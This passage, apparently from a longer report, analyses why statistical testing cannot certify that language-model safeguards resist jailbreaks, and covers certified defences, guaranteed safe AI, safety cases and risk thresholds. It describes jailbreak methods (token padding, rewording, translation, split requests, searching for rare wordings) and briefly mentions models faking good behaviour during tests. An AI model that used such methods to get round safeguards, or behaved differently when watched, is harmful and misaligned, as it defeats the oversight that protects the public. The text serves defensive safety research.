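The hourly targets are the relevant ones for a popular chatbot's classifier because dangerous requests arrive every day, even though the classifier, like an emergency shutdown, acts only when one arrives. If a chatbot receives 100 dangerous requests a day, a classifier that misses one in 10,000 will fail about every 100 days. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the classifier could miss only about one in 400,000 and still meet the least strict hourly target. Running 30,000 automated trials is easy,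 but showing that the classifier meets this target would take 1.25 million trials without a miss. The strictest target would take 1.25 billion, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

### Why testing could not certify flight software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic case against relying on such tests. It considers a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

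One shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first few faults. Extending that trend, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers who patch jailbreaks one at a time face a similar problem, because each remaining weakness tends to be harder to find than the last.

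The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, testers can measure each one's modest failure rate and multiply the rates to estimate how often versions fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. When failures are rare, more testing can't easily show whether versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and could wrongly conclude that joint failures are hundreds of times rarer than they are. The same difficulty applies to a model's layers of guards, where tests can reveal a shared weakness but no practical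 number of them can rule one out.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of software reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety integrity level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

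### When an attacker chooses the inputs

If each attempt on a safeguard succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jailbreak attempts and they all fail. By the rule of three, p could still be as high as 0.0003, with 95 percent confidence. If it is that high, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The same holds for any large number of attempts, so a test with no successes can't rule out a 95 percent chance that an equally long attack will succeed. To keep the attacker's chance below 1 percent, p has to be below one in a million. To show that, the developer would need about three million attempts that all fail, or 300 for each one the attacker makes.

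This calculation still underestimates the risk, because it assumes that the attacker draws attempts from the same pool as the tester. If one wording in a billion defeats a safeguard, a developer who replays ten million ordinary conversations has only a 1 percent chance of finding it, but an attacker can search for it. A failure rate measured with one set of users can therefore be completely different with another.

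*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also become outdated when nobody is trying to make the system fail. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but that result could stop being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

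### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from a test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance of an answer the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises in a regular way as the set grows.

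If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest of n requests, meaning the chance that one try at that request produces the harmful output, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third would bring it to about 6.1, so the forecast is that the riskiest of 10,000 requests would work about once in 460 tries.

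| Number of requests | Riskiest request works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

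The researchers also estimated the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model replies once to each of many requests. If the requests have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of producing a harmful answer, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which generalises the repeated-attempt formula. It can be high even when every probability is tiny.

The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives. The test and deployment requests also came from the same generator, and nobody adapted them to the model's replies. The method therefore gives better evidence about accidents and casual misuse than about a skilled attacker. Developers could also use it as an early warning, since they can see the highest elicitation probability rise before any harmful answer appears.

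### What a certified defence certifies

Some defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed one called erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who add meaningless-looking tokens to a harmful request to confuse a safety filter.

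In the simplest version, the procedure erases the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened one, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the prompts it checks must be the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the procedure is certain to block the version with added tokens.

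With a filter based on Meta's Llama 2, the certified detection rate was 92 percent, and with d set to 20 the procedure correctly passed 97 percent of harmless prompts. The 92 percent is the filter's accuracy on a standard set of plain harmful requests. The proof extends that accuracy to the padded versions but doesn't correct the filter's ordinary mistakes. It also gives no protection against a request that someone has reworded, translated or split into pieces, as most of the attacks in *Jailbroken* did.

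The number of checks grows quickly as the method covers more kinds of attack. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the simple version with a limit of 20 needs 21 checks. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, it needs about 2,000. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, even a limit of three requires more than 160,000 checks, and a limit of 20 requires over 10²⁰. More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless, but a filter may flag its first five words when it checks them on their own.

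### Proving safety against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want much broader guarantees. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a firm upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. Doshi and colleagues' analysis of the calendar assistant was a small example of this approach.

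The guarantee can be only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, that lower bound is about 99 percent after ten steps and 37 percent after a thousand.

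Engineers already write specifications for aircraft controllers and robots, such as avoiding a collision or staying within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful advice" from a chatbot is much harder to define. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what that person does next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that formal verification struggles with large systems and with properties that depend on meaning.

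Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that DNA synthesis machines come with no proof that they can't make smallpox, and drones come with no proof that they can't crash. Such proofs would be extremely valuable, so he takes their absence as a sign that they are impractical.

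Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds where engineers understand the surroundings well, as in an aircraft or a power grid. But a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers would require so many doubtful assumptions that stating them might add little confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which supports research of this kind, accepts that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

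### What cheap proofs changed

Part of Dickson's argument concerns cost, which has fallen sharply. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that formal verification was still mostly confined to research projects, but expected AI to bring it into general use.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports an early success. Anthropic's Claude, with little human guidance and no special training in proof, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. It then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original. Nobody has to trust Claude, because a small separate program checks every step of the proof. By June, engineers were applying the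 method to Microsoft's encryption library. Slides from Lean (2026) quote one of them, Son Ho: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

The zlib theorem also shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Two programs that merely copied the data would satisfy the same property without compressing anything. In September a programmer at Tweag (2026) tried writing just the specifications and a little code, leaving the rest of the code and all the proofs to a language model. The test project was a small program for solving logic problems, which already had a fairly clear specification. A rule such as "never help a poisoner" has no such specification, and making proofs easier to produce would not supply one.

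The British research agency ARIA, which funds Dalrymple's programme, had intended to pay for specialised AI systems that could carry out the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this part because general models improved so quickly. Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes the revised plans as of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and starts with cybersecurity. ARIA no longer expects early international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

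For language models, the most promising targets for proof are the ordinary programs around them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties that developers could prove, for example that an agent can reach only approved systems or that a process can read only certain files. A proof could rule out faults in the interpreter that CaMeL's guarantee depends on. It might also have caught the fault that let Anthropic's prototype keep sending text after its classifier had flagged an answer. But such a proof would not show that the classifier had flagged the right answers.

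### Arguing from the attacker's effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical assistant with dangerous capabilities and several safeguards. They accept that some attacks will succeed but argue that succeeding would take most would-be attackers too long.

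The developer first pays skilled testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long each answer takes. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one. Experts then estimate four things: how many people a year attempt the harm, how long they persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success does. Annual risk is

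R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. Safeguards stretch out p(t), because an attacker now has to spend extra time on jailbreaks to make the same progress.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and each would have a 1 percent chance of success after 100 days' work with an unguarded assistant. If 40 percent persist that long, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.04 a year. If evading safeguards adds 150 days and only 4 percent persist for the full 250, the expected number falls to 0.004. If 0.001 attacks a year would have succeeded without the assistant, releasing it with safeguards adds 0.003 a year, or about one more successful attack every 330 years. The developer multiplies this rate by the damage an attack would cause and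 compares the result with a limit set in advance.

A weakness found after release doesn't automatically defeat this argument. The developer keeps testing the system, pays outsiders for jailbreaks, retrains the guards every day, and promises to correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the guards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed months to finish their projects. Correcting the system within a month was therefore quick enough, and the developer could restrict access if no repair worked.

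By this reasoning, the bypass that led the government to suspend Fable 5 would matter mainly for how much harm it allowed before it was fixed. The argument is much weaker for attacks that take days, as some cyberattacks do, or that need only a few answers from the model, and it fails for a model that people have already downloaded.

The example also covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and partly supports this with evidence that 2024 models could not reliably fake good behaviour. A developer would need new evidence for a later model. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main advantage over a jailbreak rate alone is that critics can see which estimate they disagree with and how much it changes the answer.

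### How much risk to accept

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If an additional classifier would prevent £1 million of expected harm a year, a developer held to this standard would probably have to add it at a cost of £2 million, but probably not at £50 million.

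Guidance from the regulator, HSE, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies in between. It sets a point at which engineers can stop adding barriers, which Hansson left to their judgement. It is also more explicit about cost than the EU AI Act's duty to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". But applying it requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, the kind of calculation Hansson distrusted.

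Another approach compares a new model with what people can already use. Anthropic argued this way about Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk that would exist if the developer released nothing. The comparison makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if the comparison is repeated over many releases, the total risk can grow without limit. If ten releases in a row each add 10 percent to the existing risk, each looks like a small step, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6.

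Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to prove that their systems do. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that trying to prevent harm from a superintelligent opponent is not enough and that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

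The case for a stricter bar is that some failures may be too severe to learn from. Engineers learned to build better bridges partly because many early ones fell down. Dalrymple and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Society could survive those collapses, but it might not survive an engineered pandemic. HSE already applies a version of this idea, since its guidance treats an accident that could kill 50 people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. A strict bar also delays useful models, including ones that help defenders find software flaws or develop vaccines. That delay is a good reason to reserve the bar for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and to apply something like ALARP to sycophancy or offensive language.

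By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, no practical amount of testing can show that a guard fails only once in a billion hours. To meet that standard, a developer would have to show that the harm would be limited even if every guard failed, because the model lacks the knowledge or the agent lacks the permission to cause more.
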